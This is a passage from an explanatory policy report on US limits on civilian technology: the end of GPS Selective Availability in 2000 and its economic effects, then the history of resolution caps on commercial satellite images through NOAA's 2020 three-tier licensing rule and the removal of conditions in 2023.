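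If the aim was to stop Galileo, it failed, since Europe went on to build the system. It may have failed because ending SA left the American military in control of GPS. Pace and colleagues at RAND had found in 1995 that foreign users worried mainly about that control, and less about whether SA was on. European governments also wanted work for their own industry, which a better American signal could not provide.

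Two other theories circulated at the time. Some people thought the United States wanted to impress delegates at the World Radiocommunication Conference in Istanbul, which opened a week after the announcement and where the country was defending the radio frequencies used for satellite navigation. Others suspected an attempt to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. Money denied that the conference was a motive, though he said the change would be welcome there. The memo mentions neither the conference nor the campaign. Either might explain the hurry in the last week of April, but not a review that began in December 1998.

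### Why a promise was not enough

Clinton's order allowed the military to turn SA back on and barred the Pentagon from any action that would prevent this. Berger and Lane explained that removing SA from the satellites would be expensive, and that SA might be useful if an unexpected threat emerged quickly. The president's public statement did not mention this part of the order.

The aviation industry objected because SA could return. Aviation Today explained that the FAA's correction system and the receivers that used it would still need complicated software to handle SA. Manufacturers would also have to test and certify this software while the satellites were sending no SA errors to test it on. This work would be necessary even with a promise not to use SA, because designers of safety equipment have to allow for anything the satellites can do.

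Pace and colleagues had warned in 1995 that statements of American intentions would probably not satisfy foreign governments, especially where the safety of ships and aircraft was at stake. A later president could withdraw the promise with an order as short as Clinton's, most likely in a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again on 21 March 2003 as the invasion of Iraq began, the government assured the public that civilian GPS would remain available and accurate. *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, collects these statements.

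The United States did not bring SA back in either case. This fits the defenders' 1995 warning that civilian dependence would make SA very hard to restore. It also fits Cohen's judgement that SA had little military use, because the government went through the attacks and two wars without it.

On 18 September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without SA, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. The government's page on *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent and remove a source of uncertainty that had concerned civilian users worldwide. The secretary of transportation announced the change to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for air travel.

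The new satellites made the promise much harder to break because they lack the feature, so no one can order it switched on. But the change was slow to take effect, because the first GPS III satellite reached orbit only in December 2018 and the older satellites stayed in service alongside it.

### How much of the value of GPS came from ending SA?

Civilian use of GPS grew quickly while SA was on. The two academies counted hundreds of thousands of users in 1995, and by May 2000 the White House put the number at more than 4 million. Sales also grew, although the estimates below use different definitions of the market.

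| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World market in 1995 | about $2 billion | Two academies |
| World market in 2000, as forecast in 1995 | at least $11 billion | Two academies |
| Sales of commercial equipment in 2000, as forecast in 1995 | about $8.5 billion | Pace and colleagues |
| Market in 2000 | $8 billion | White House |
| Market in 2003, as forecast in 2000 | more than $16 billion | White House |

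Growth from $2 billion to $8 billion in five years is about 32 percent a year, so the market was already growing rapidly while SA was on. The White House's forecast for the three years after the switch-off implies slower growth, about 26 percent a year. This doesn't show that ending SA had no effect, because young markets usually slow down as they get bigger.

The 1995 studies disagreed about how much SA was limiting the market. The National Research Council, using an analysis by the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton, expected the number of users in North America to rise substantially without SA. Pace and colleagues thought the effect was unclear. A leading manufacturer had told them that buyers cared more about price than accuracy, and those who needed high accuracy could already get corrections.

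The best-known estimate of the total value of GPS is much larger than these sales figures because it counts benefits to users. A 2019 study for NIST by the research institute RTI International put the benefits to the American private sector at about $1.4 trillion up to 2017. The study compared GPS with a world that had to rely on other technologies, not with GPS degraded by SA, so its total doesn't estimate what the decision in 2000 was worth.

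The breakdown gives a rough idea of how much ending SA could have contributed. About half of RTI's total came from telecommunications, where networks use GPS mainly for its time signal. SA raised the error in that signal from about 200 to 340 nanoseconds, but phone networks already relied on GPS before the switch-off. At the briefing on 1 May 2000, a transportation official told reporters that they used GPS whenever they made a phone call. Surveyors and oil companies, who account for a smaller share, could rely on corrections whether SA was on or off.

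Ending SA probably mattered most for cars and phones. An error of 100 metres can put a driver on the wrong street. Navigation devices that don't use a correction service work much better when the error is only 10 or 20 metres. Vehicle tracking and navigation, together with location services on phones and other consumer devices, made up about 40 percent of RTI's total, or a little over $500 billion.

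Only part of that sum can be due to the end of SA. Drivers in Japan were already buying GPS navigation in 1995, and the later boom also depended on cheap chips, digital maps and smartphones. If SA had stayed on, phone companies could have sent corrections over their own networks. Ending SA removed the need for those corrections and made simple receivers useful everywhere at once, but no one has measured that benefit separately.

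## How did the limits on commercial image sharpness work?

A resolution cap was a condition in a company's licence that set the sharpest image it could sell. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which governed these licences, contains no figure for resolution, so officials could change a cap without asking Congress.

### Who needed a licence

According to the U.S. Code (1996), the act applied to anyone under American jurisdiction who operated a private imaging satellite, directly or through a subsidiary. Companies applied for a licence from the secretary of commerce, whose department handled applications through NOAA. Before granting one, the secretary had to consult other agencies and state in writing that the applicant would respect the country's national security concerns and international obligations. The secretary could also attach conditions to a licence, and used them to cap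 image sharpness.

The act gave the secretary 120 days to decide on an application. If the department missed the deadline, it only had to tell the applicant which issues were still open and how to resolve them. A slow review therefore had little consequence for the government, while the applicant had to wait.

A company that broke its licence faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. At the maximum rate, a year of fines would come to $3.65 million, about one percent of the average yearly value of a contract that the imaging company DigitalGlobe later held with the government. The secretary could also ask a federal court to stop the satellite's operations immediately, which was probably a stronger deterrent.

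President George H. W. Bush presented the act as a way to help business, writing in his signing statement that it would remove unnecessary restrictions on privately gathered data and streamline licensing (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). But the act didn't specify how sharp images could be, and officials had no agreed policy on this until 1994.

### The 1994 directive and foreign availability

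Until then, the government had refused to export imaging satellites and had not encouraged American companies to sell high-quality pictures from their own. Samuel Berger, later Clinton's national security adviser, described this practice in a memo of 3 March 1994, released with the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). Companies had applied for licences anyway, and a backlog had built up.

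Berger gave the president several reasons to change course. Farmers, mapmakers and oil companies wanted detailed images. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and Israel, India and others were developing the ability to take such pictures, so the American lead was shrinking. As the technology spread, the government also had fewer secrets to protect.

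Clinton signed the directive, known as PDD-23, on 9 March. It directed officials to look favourably on any satellite whose performance and image quality were "available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace", and gave the French SPOT satellites and the American Landsat series as examples. This provision was an early form of the foreign availability test, under which officials check whether customers can already buy a comparable product from sources outside US control. The 1994 version was more generous to applicants because it also counted products that suppliers had only planned.

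The test set out when officials should favour an application, but they could still license something sharper than the market offered. In April 1994, a month after the directive, the government licensed a satellite with one-metre resolution, which became Ikonos. No foreign company was selling such images then, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) notes that the only commercial satellites with a resolution of around one metre were still American when officials began writing the next policy in the early 2000s. The government was letting its companies lead the market, which fits the directive's stated goal of supporting American industry. The White House expected worldwide sales of satellite images and imaging systems to grow from nearly $400 million to more than $2 billion by the end of the decade.

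The directive also gave the government ways to check that companies kept to their licences. Each company had to keep a record of everything it had told its satellite to photograph in the past year and let officials inspect that record. Companies needed the Commerce Department's approval to change how their satellites operated. The directive also let the government interrupt a satellite's service in a crisis, a separate power known as shutter control.

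According to Berger's memo, agencies disagreed about whether the commerce secretary still had a choice in licensing once the defence or state secretary had decided which conditions were necessary. The directive deliberately left this open, so the Commerce Department had good reason to wait until the other departments agreed.

Delays became common, and in March 1998 staff at the National Security Council admitted that applications for advanced satellites had "languished for months" between agencies and gone back to companies without a decision. Their memo is in the Clinton Presidential Library's *PDD/NSC-23* (1994), a file that also covers later years. The White House responded by setting deadlines, mainly for applications to export whole satellites. It also ordered a survey, within 60 days, of what was or would soon be for sale on the world market, although officials had already been applying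 a test based on that market for four years.

The Commerce Department still granted many licences under this system. In a study for the department, RAND counted 17 granted to American companies between January 1993 and the early 2000s.

### From 1 metre to 0.5 metres

Space Imaging, the owner of Ikonos, next wanted to build a sharper satellite. Its new licence, dated 6 December 2000, allowed black-and-white images at half a metre, and the company planned colour images at two metres. In its announcement, *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information*, the company said that customers would be able to see picnic tables, large farm animals and individual bushes, but not recognise people.

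The half-metre licence also required the company to wait 24 hours between taking an image and delivering it. Cole (2001) explained in *Space* that the delay was meant to stop an enemy from using the images to target American forces in near real time. A day's delay protects a column of trucks, which will have driven on, but not a runway or a bunker. The government was evidently more worried about moving targets than fixed ones, at least at this resolution.

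At first the half-metre cap did not limit what anyone could buy. The best commercial cameras in 2000 had a resolution of only about 80 centimetres, according to *Satellite Firms Want Rules Eased for Intel-Quality Images* (Marks, 2013). The cap began to restrict sales only when companies launched satellites with sharper cameras.

The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced PDD-23 that April, but the half-metre cap stayed in place. Meanwhile, the government was becoming an important customer. In September 2004 its mapping agency, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, signed a contract under its NextView programme to secure access to half-metre commercial images, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NGA Awards NextView Remote Sensing Data Buys* (2004).

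Foreign competition had a clearer influence on radar satellites. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is radar imaging from a moving satellite, which works at night and through cloud. In August 2009 NOAA licensed the arms company Northrop Grumman to operate a one-metre SAR satellite, the first American commercial licence for radar images that sharp. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Approval for 1-Meter Commercial Radar Satellite* (2009) explained that foreign companies dominated this market and that the licence would give American industry a chance to compete. The United States was catching up in radar, whereas it had licensed one-metre images from ordinary cameras before foreign companies sold them.

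### What buyers lost

By 2013 DigitalGlobe was the only American company selling high-resolution satellite images. Most of its customers got blurred copies of images from its two sharpest satellites, but a few American defence and intelligence agencies could buy the originals, as Marks reported.

To make a coarser copy, a company combines neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image has a GSD of 0.25 metres and the cap is 0.5 metres. Each pixel in the copy then covers four pixels in the original and takes their average brightness. If two of the four show a white line with a brightness of 200 and the other two show dark road with a brightness of 40, the new pixel has a brightness of 120. Four pixels of grey concrete, each with a brightness of 120, give the same result, so the buyer can't tell from that pixel whether the line was there.

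DigitalGlobe pointed out in *Regulatory Change Will Help Our Customers See the Earth More clearly!* that a company can blur a sharp image, but no software can put the missing detail back. Resolution caps were therefore harder to get around than Selective Availability. GPS users could correct the degraded signal with differential correction, but the buyer of a blurred image needed another picture from a foreign satellite or an aircraft.

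The share of pixels lost to the 0.5-metre cap depended on the satellite. GeoEye-1 had a GSD of 0.41 metres, so a copy at 0.5 metres had about 67 percent as many pixels as the original. A copy from WorldView-2, which had a GSD of 0.46 metres, kept about 85 percent. But DigitalGlobe was about to launch WorldView-3, with a GSD of 0.31 metres, and its copies would have had only 38 percent as many pixels.

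An ordinary car makes these figures easier to picture. If it is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, it covers 8.1 square metres of ground. Dividing that by the area of one pixel gives the number of pixels on the car:

| GSD | Pixels on the car | What had this resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | Images on sale over the web in 1999 |
| 1 m | 8 | Space Imaging's 1994 licence |
| 0.5 m | 32 | Cap from 2000 |
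| 0.41 m | 48 | GeoEye-1's original images |
| 0.31 m | 84 | WorldView-3's original images |
| 0.25 m | 130 | Cap agreed in 2014 |

At a resolution of 1 metre, a car is between four and five pixels long and about two wide, so an analyst can tell that there is a vehicle but not much more. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) expected buyers of one-metre images to be able to tell trucks from tanks, both of which are larger than cars. At 0.5 metres, the car is nine pixels long and its outline starts to show. At 0.25 metres, it is 18 pixels long and seven wide, which may be enough to tell the windscreen from the bonnet.

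People remain too small to identify at any of these resolutions. A standing person seen from directly above covers perhaps 0.5 by 0.3 metres, which is less than one pixel at 0.5-metre resolution and between two and three pixels at 0.25 metres. Walter Scott, DigitalGlobe's founder and chief technology officer, told Marks that people look like "blobs" even at 20 centimetres. When Marks called the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups, none had taken a position against sharper images, though they said they had not studied the question closely.

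### Why optics also set a limit

A company couldn't make its images as sharp as it liked even without a cap. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so a telescope turns each point on the ground into a small disc. If two points are too close together, their discs merge. The smallest distance at which a satellite looking straight down can still separate them is roughly:

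1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror diameter

For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and a satellite at an altitude of 600 kilometres with a mirror one metre across, the formula gives a resolution of 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 600,000 ÷ 1, or about 0.40 metres. Doubling the mirror's width halves this distance. At the same altitude, the mirror must be about 0.4 metres across for a resolution of 1 metre, 0.8 metres for 0.5 metres, 1.6 metres for 0.25 metres, and 4 metres for 0.1 metres.

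These figures are a rough threshold, because designers can make pixels a little narrower than the disc. A satellite can also fly lower. At 300 kilometres, a mirror half the size would do the same job, but the denser air there slows the satellite and brings it down sooner.

Each halving of the GSD therefore needs a mirror twice as wide, and usually a heavier satellite and a larger rocket.

Aircraft avoid most of this problem because they fly much lower. By the same formula, a camera with a lens only 5 centimetres across can separate points 4 centimetres apart from an altitude of 3 kilometres. The resolution caps in satellite licences did not apply to aerial photographs. Scott pointed out that aircraft already took images as sharp as 5 centimetres in more than 90 countries (Wait, 2013, *NOAA Asked To OK Sharper Satellite Images*).

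### The security case for a cap

The US government restricted sales of images sharper than half a metre to keep its intelligence advantage, according to Route Fifty's *Satellite imagery provider gets nod to sell higher res images* (2014). Foreign armies could buy commercial images, and sharper ones might help them identify equipment at an American base or plan an attack on it. Lawrie Jordan, the director of imagery at the mapping company Esri, said in the article that governments had also worried that images would expose secret facilities, though he thought existing laws already protected such information.

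Caps on image sharpness could delay the spread of high-resolution satellite imaging even if they couldn't stop it. In AFCEA's *Satellite Images Capture Picture Perfect Future*, Martin Faga, the head of the research organisation MITRE, said that the United States commonly leads in a technology for some years and shares it with only a few countries before it moves into the commercial sector. On this view, a cap was worthwhile if it made the lead last a few years longer, and officials could loosen the cap when the lead was gone.

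The comparison with aircraft does little to weaken this case. Anyone can hire a plane to photograph a city in a friendly country, but a hostile state can't normally fly one over an American base. DigitalGlobe itself advertised satellites as a way to get images where closed airspace or danger kept aircraft out, and those were also the places where a cap on sharpness protected something.

### DigitalGlobe's request

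In May 2013 DigitalGlobe asked the Commerce Department to let it sell images at 0.25 metres. WorldView-3 was due for launch the following year, and Scott told Wait that the company's licence would not let it use the satellite's full capabilities.

DigitalGlobe's request relied heavily on foreign competition. The company cited other governments' plans for satellites that would produce sharper images than it was allowed to sell, according to *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* (Clark, 2014). India had announced Cartosat 3, with a reported resolution of 25 centimetres, and Japan was designing a satellite with a resolution better than 30 centimetres. Scott compared the American cap to "closing the barn door after the cows are out in the next country". Marks reported that companies in France and Russia had asked their own governments for permission to sell sharper images.

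The evidence only partly supported Scott's comparison. DigitalGlobe's main rival was the European company Airbus, which sold images from the two French Pléiades satellites. These had a real resolution of 70 centimetres, and Airbus used software to produce images with pixels 50 centimetres wide. DigitalGlobe coarsened its 41-centimetre images to 50 centimetres, so both products were labelled as 50-centimetre images, but DigitalGlobe's still contained more detail. Scott accepted that the French satellites couldn't reach 25 centimetres, and DigitalGlobe described its own images as better than any other commercial product.

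DigitalGlobe was therefore asking for relief from competition that mostly lay in the future, but its request was reasonable. Planned products had counted under the 1994 directive, and a company has to order a satellite years before it can sell pictures. If the government had waited until India and Japan were selling 25-centimetre images, American companies would have lost customers before they could respond.

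The cap also hurt American companies on image quality, where they were most likely to beat foreign rivals. RAND had found that many of these rivals, including France's SPOT, Canada's RADARSAT-1 and India's IRS satellites, depended on funding from governments that didn't expect image sales to cover the full cost. Scott made the same complaint about Pléiades. A private company would struggle to beat a subsidised rival on price, so it needed a better product, but the cap made the products look alike.

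### The long review

NOAA had to consult the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and told DigitalGlobe it would need more than the usual 120 days. The petition was sealed, and NOAA refused to discuss it. Scott called the process "fairly opaque". In October 2013 Jeffrey Tarr, DigitalGlobe's chief executive, told investors that the restrictions were outdated and put American industry at an unreasonable disadvantage.

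The intelligence agencies changed their position first. At a conference in Tampa in the spring of 2014, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, announced that they had agreed to support sharper commercial images. Defense Media Network's *Intelligence Agencies, USSOCOM Signal Support for Higher Resolution Commercial Satellite Imagery* reports the reasons officials gave there. Betty Sapp, who led the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, did not want her agency to do anything that companies could do. If companies took on more of the routine work, she could design the government's satellites for other tasks.

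Admiral William McRaven, the head of US Special Operations Command, opposed the cap because it made the pictures he could share with allies less useful. He often couldn't show them the government's best images because those were secret, but he could share a commercial picture with anyone.

The cap also raised the government's costs. DigitalGlobe's ten-year, $3.5 billion contract with the mapping agency brought in about 35 percent of the company's revenue in 2012. Only a few agencies could buy the sharpest images, so they had to cover the cost of producing them. Scott argued that everyone would pay less if DigitalGlobe could sell the same images to companies such as Google. Although this argument came from a supplier seeking permission to sell more, it is sound because a satellite costs nearly the same to build and launch however many customers it has.

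An official quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *Dark Skies, Bright Future* later gave a similar explanation, saying the government had decided that the benefits of a stronger industry for defence and intelligence outweighed the risks of looser limits. Foreign competition helped DigitalGlobe's case, but the officials who spoke in Tampa talked mostly about their own work. These public statements suggest that officials accepted the change largely because their agencies would gain from it.

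### The decision of June 2014

The request went to the White House for final approval, and DigitalGlobe announced on 11 June 2014 that it had received permission. The review had taken about 13 months, more than three times the standard 120 days.

The decision let DigitalGlobe immediately sell images from GeoEye-1 and WorldView-2 at full sharpness. According to DigitalGlobe's announcement, it could sell black-and-white images at 0.25 metres and colour images at 1 metre only from six months after WorldView-3 became operational. Clark reports that the six months ran from the launch, but the company's own wording is probably more reliable. The launch was planned for August, so commercial customers would have to wait for these images until at least February 2015.

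Neither the company nor the government publicly explained the delay. It made American agencies the only buyers of WorldView-3's sharpest images for the satellite's first six months of service. The government would still have its own spy satellites after this exclusive access ended.

The looser limits could bring DigitalGlobe $400 million in additional business, according to a Reuters report reproduced in *北米連携センター定期報告*, a bulletin from the Japanese research institute NICT. The company had a second satellite of similar quality, GeoEye-2, almost finished and waiting in a factory. Officials had said in May that looser limits could increase demand enough to justify launching it sooner.

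The new cap again allowed slightly sharper images than commercial satellites could take. WorldView-3's resolution was 0.31 metres in black and white and 1.24 metres in colour, so after the six months DigitalGlobe would not have to blur any of its images. But until a new rule in 2020, the caps had no expiry date, so a company that built a satellite sharper than 0.25 metres would have had to apply again and wait for the same agencies to agree.

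## How did the 2020 licensing rule put an end date on restrictions?

Since 20 July 2020, the US government has been able to put special limits on a commercial imaging satellite only if nobody else sells comparable images. Those limits normally expire within three years, and only the secretary of defence or the secretary of state can ask to extend them.

### What was wrong with the old system

Limits on American companies protected secrets well when those companies had few rivals, but achieved little if customers could buy the same picture abroad. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it, lists 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, but foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 systems since 2006.

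Radar was the clearest case. American licences allowed SAR images no sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 metres. These figures are the impulse response, the width of the spot that a single point makes in the image. The foreign images could separate about four times as many points in the same area.

Loosening a limit as soon as a foreign company had passed it would still have left American companies "no better than tied for first place", as NOAA put it. An American company that could sell radar images at 0.2 metres would have had to wait until a foreign rival sold them first.

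### The 2019 proposal and the objections to it

In May 2018, President Trump ordered a review of the licensing regulations. A year later, NOAA published a draft rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019), which would have sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security.

A satellite counted as low-risk if its black-and-white images were no sharper than 15 metres and its colour images no sharper than 30 metres, about the level of the government's own Landsat series. Its owner could fly no more than three satellites, photograph the same spot no more than once in 24 hours and have no foreign shareholders. NOAA expected about 40 percent of systems to qualify, most of them run by universities and other educational institutions.

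All other satellites would have been high-risk, with fixed limits on what their owners could sell. Images could have been no sharper than 0.25 metres for radar, 30 metres for night images, and 3.7 metres for short-wave infrared. Companies also could not have sold night or infrared images of certain secret sites at any resolution, or told outsiders which sites these were.

The draft was more transparent than the old system, in which companies often learned of their conditions only when they received a licence. It would also have loosened some limits, but most of the 27 public comments described it as too restrictive. Commenters complained that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. That was plausible, since the 15-metre threshold was thirty times coarser than the cap Space Imaging had received in 2000.

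Commenters also objected to putting technical limits into a regulation, which made the limits look permanent. NOAA planned to review the limits at least every two years, but each change would need new public rulemaking. Many warned that such a rigid system could set the industry back, perhaps by decades.

NOAA responded to these complaints by sorting satellites according to what other companies already sold, as several commenters and its own industry advisory committee had suggested. It decided against choosing more generous figures because it would have had to keep revising them as foreign satellites improved.

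The draft rule worried investors because it would have let the Pentagon require technical changes to a high-risk satellite after its owner had received a licence, possibly with compensation. The final rule dropped that power and bars the government from adding conditions to an existing licence unless the company asks for a change that moves its satellite into a stricter category.

### The three licence tiers

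The rule sorts satellites into three tiers, which are licence categories rather than capability tiers. However, a limit on a Tier 3 satellite can create a capability tier between the government and other buyers.

| Licence tier | Who already sells comparable data | Duties beyond the basic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Someone without an American licence, usually a foreign company | None |
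| Tier 2 | Only companies with American licences | Obey temporary orders to stop taking or selling images; get the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 duties, plus any temporary conditions that the Defense or State Department considers necessary |

The basic conditions are mostly administrative. Companies must report technical faults within seven days, confirm each year that the facts in their licence are still true, and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. The separate limit on images of Israel also applies in every tier.

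Tier 1 is a stronger form of the foreign availability test. In 1994, a comparable foreign product gave officials a reason to favour an application. Under the 2020 rule, it normally removes their power to limit the satellite. NOAA freed Tier 1 companies even from temporary orders to withhold images, reasoning that an order to American companies could not keep a picture from an enemy who could buy it elsewhere.

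The test depends on two definitions. Data are "available" if someone other than a government can obtain them readily and consistently. Images from a foreign spy satellite don't count unless its government releases them, and a single unusual sale wouldn't count either. Data are "substantially the same" if a customer could use them as a substitute. Officials compare features such as image sharpness, the kinds of light recorded, and how often the satellite can return to the same place. A foreign satellite that takes equally sharp images but returns much less often might not be a match.

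Officials judge a satellite by the best images it could take, even if its owner plans to sell coarser ones. They count only products already on sale, whereas the 1994 directive also counted planned ones. The department's announcement of the rule, the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*, refers to data "already planned or available", but the regulation does not mention planned data.

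A satellite can move to a lower tier when foreign companies catch up, but the government can't move it back up. If the only foreign competitor later goes out of business, the American satellite stays in Tier 1.

### How a temporary condition starts and ends

The procedure is in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. NOAA tells the Defense and State departments about each new Tier 3 satellite. The departments then have 21 days to propose conditions and say how long these should last.

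NOAA must then try to write the least restrictive condition possible. It considers whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether it covers only data that nobody else sells. It also considers whether the government or the company could deal with the risk another way.

This review protects companies less than it seems to, because NOAA must accept the two departments' findings on these points. If the Pentagon finds a risk specific and compelling, NOAA can't overrule that finding, although it can take a dispute to a higher level of government. The company can appeal the procedure but not the military reasoning, so the time limit is the more important safeguard.

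A condition can last one year at first. The year begins when the company gives the government images good enough to show what the satellite can do, or when the Defense or State Department gets comparable images elsewhere, whichever comes first. Time spent building and launching the satellite doesn't count, because the government has no images from it to study yet.

NOAA can extend the condition twice, by up to a year each time. The department that wants the extension must show that the original considerations still justify it, and the company must receive at least 60 days' notice. After three years, the request must come from the secretary of defence or the secretary of state, who must make the same case for the condition and can't delegate the request.

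The rule doesn't limit the number of these personal requests. A secretary could keep a condition in place for the satellite's whole working life, so three years is only the default. But a condition now expires unless a cabinet member takes responsibility for extending it, whereas under the old system it stayed in place until someone acted to remove it.

### Why the government took on the burden

Companies protected military secrets under the earlier caps by giving up sales, but the 2020 rule gives the government up to three years to protect its own secrets, for example by moving sensitive work indoors or changing when it takes place. Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, said much of the burden had moved to "the national security community", according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats* (2020).

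Lifting a limit is easy to defend when a foreign company sells the same images, because the military has to hide from that company's satellites anyway. It is harder to defend for Tier 3, where a limit on one American company would keep the images from everyone else. NOAA argued that the technology would eventually spread abroad, so the military would have to adapt, and an American satellite gave it an early chance to practise. Officials also thought a permanent limit would encourage foreign companies to build what American ones could not sell.

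NOAA gave little evidence for that last point. It wrote that strict regulation had "arguably" driven some companies to set up abroad, but named none. The argument also works better for some secrets than for others, since the military can cover a new aircraft but can't move a missile field in three years. NOAA accepted that the government might not be able to protect itself as well as it wanted in that period, and the secretaries can ask for more time in such cases.

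### Three imagined satellites

Suppose an American company wants to sell radar images at 0.24 metres, and a foreign company already sells equivalent ones. NOAA has seven days to check that the application is complete and another seven to assign a tier, which here is Tier 1. It must decide on the licence within 60 days of finding the application complete, and so within 67 days of the company applying. Once licensed, the company can sell everything its satellite produces except images of Israel sharper than the legal limit. Under the 2019 draft, it would have had to coarsen its images to 0.25 metres and could not have sent radar data to any ground station outside the United States.

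A second company plans to sell infrared images at 10-metre resolution, which only other American companies sell. Its satellite belongs in Tier 2. The company can normally sell its images freely, but it must be able to withhold them when ordered to, and to encrypt its data immediately if the order requires it. When a foreign company starts selling similar images, the satellite moves to Tier 1 and its owner no longer has to obey such orders.

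A third company's satellite has a camera with a GSD of 0.15 metres when nobody sells images sharper than 0.25 metres, so it is in Tier 3. The Pentagon asks for a condition that bars the company from selling images sharper than 0.25 metres to anyone except American agencies. The company receives its licence in February 2027 and delivers its first good images on 1 June 2028, so the condition expires a year later, on 1 June 2029.

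On 3 March 2029, 90 days before the condition is due to expire, NOAA reminds the Defense and State departments. They have until 2 April to ask for an extension, which is also the deadline for notifying the company. With two full extensions, the condition lasts until 1 June 2031, more than four years after the licence. If the satellite works for seven years, its owner can sell its best images for at least the last four, unless a secretary personally asks for more time. If a foreign company starts selling comparable images in 2030, NOAA can move the satellite to Tier 1, which ends the condition early.

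A second American company that built the same camera in 2029 would also be in Tier 3, because the first company's images are not "available" while the condition keeps them off the market. Once the condition expires and sales begin, newcomers with the same camera would go into Tier 2.

### The first test in 2023

The first set of temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, exactly three years after the rule took effect. NOAA had expected one year to be enough in many cases, but these conditions lasted the full three. The agency removed 39 conditions from Tier 3 licences and announced the change on 7 August in the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*.

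NOAA removed all the temporary limits on SAR satellites that use the X-band, a range of radio waves about three centimetres long. It also removed some limits on photographing other satellites and on how quickly satellites could return to the same place. For certain kinds of imaging, it reduced worldwide restrictions to less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. That could still be up to about 5 million square kilometres, an area larger than India that could include many military bases.

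Umbra gained most visibly. Its radar satellites could produce images at about 16 centimetres, but its licence had stopped it from selling anything sharper than 25 centimetres to ordinary customers. On the day of the announcement, Umbra (2023) released a 16-centimetre image and called it the sharpest commercial satellite image ever published. An area the size of the car in the earlier example covers about 130 resolution cells at 25 centimetres and about 316 at 16 centimetres.

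The old condition had also affected Umbra's complex data, the full record of the returning radar waves from which a computer builds the picture. Todd Master, the company's chief operating officer, explained in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) that Umbra could sell complex data sharper than 25 centimetres only to the US government. But the sharpness of a radar image varies with the angle between the satellite and the target, so some images came out slightly sharper than intended. Umbra had to withhold the complex data for those images from scientists and analysts who wanted it, and needed a complicated internal system to separate the data it could sell from the data it could not.

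The temporary limit had kept Umbra close to the 24 centimetres that foreign companies were already selling in 2020. Joe Morrison, a vice president at Umbra, wrote that NOAA had long waited for a foreign company to offer a capability before allowing American companies to offer it, according to SpaceNews. The Pentagon's temporary conditions in effect continued that policy for three more years. In 2023 the government let Umbra sell 16-centimetre images, which no foreign rival had matched, because the temporary conditions had reached their deadline.

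Rick Spinrad, the head of NOAA, said the agency had promised to lift the restrictions after three years and had done so. This was mostly true, but the secretary of defence had personally asked to keep a small number of conditions, and NOAA agreed. He has to renew the request every year to keep them in place. NOAA didn't reveal what these conditions were or which companies they applied to.

A Commerce Department official told Breaking Defense that the other limits ended because the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping them. The test showed that the deadline could end most limits on the most advanced satellites. Officials did not explain what the military had done during the three years to protect itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ready.

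### The rule since 2023

The rule was still in force on 6 August 2026, and the government had not amended it since publishing it in May 2020. In July 2026, the trade publication SatNews (2026) described the three-tier system as the one NOAA was using. In March 2026, the Commerce Department proposed a certificate for unusual space activities, but satellites that photograph the Earth don't qualify because existing rules already cover them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The House of Representatives passed the *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would shorten the 1992 act's review period from 120 days to the 60 that the rule already allows.

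Under the rule, NOAA's average time to issue a licence fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023, although a Commerce Department report covered by WorldECR (2025) gave an average of 21 days. These figures leave out some of the waiting, because companies usually discuss their plans with officials before they apply, and the 60-day review period starts only when NOAA accepts an application as complete. Companies complained in 2024 that this earlier stage was unpredictable and opaque, according to a briefing by the licensing office (Office of Space Commerce, *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs*, 2024).

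According to the briefing, people talked when the rule was issued of measuring its success by the number of Tier 2 licences. A Tier 2 satellite is ahead of foreign competition, and its owner must still obey temporary orders to withhold images, so both industry and the military gain something. But SpaceNews reported that in early 2023 there were 71 licences in Tier 1, for satellites with foreign equivalents, 23 in Tier 3, for satellites with no equivalent at all, and none in Tier 2. The number of commercial companies with licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, but the office was still asking how the rule had affected industry and national security.

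NOAA kept removing conditions in 2023 and by the end of the year had cut a total of 69 from 11 licences, according to Payload's *The Future of CRSRA With Its New Director*. Sarah Brothers, who had just taken over the licensing office and its staff of four, warned companies not to expect changes on that scale every year.

The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have announced whether the secretary of defence renewed the remaining conditions in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The conditions are part of individual licences, and the rule doesn't require the government to publish them or to say when a secretary has extended one. The satellite industry's trade association, SIA, praises the 2020 rule in *Remote Sensing* but still asks for regular reviews so that outdated conditions don't hold American companies back.

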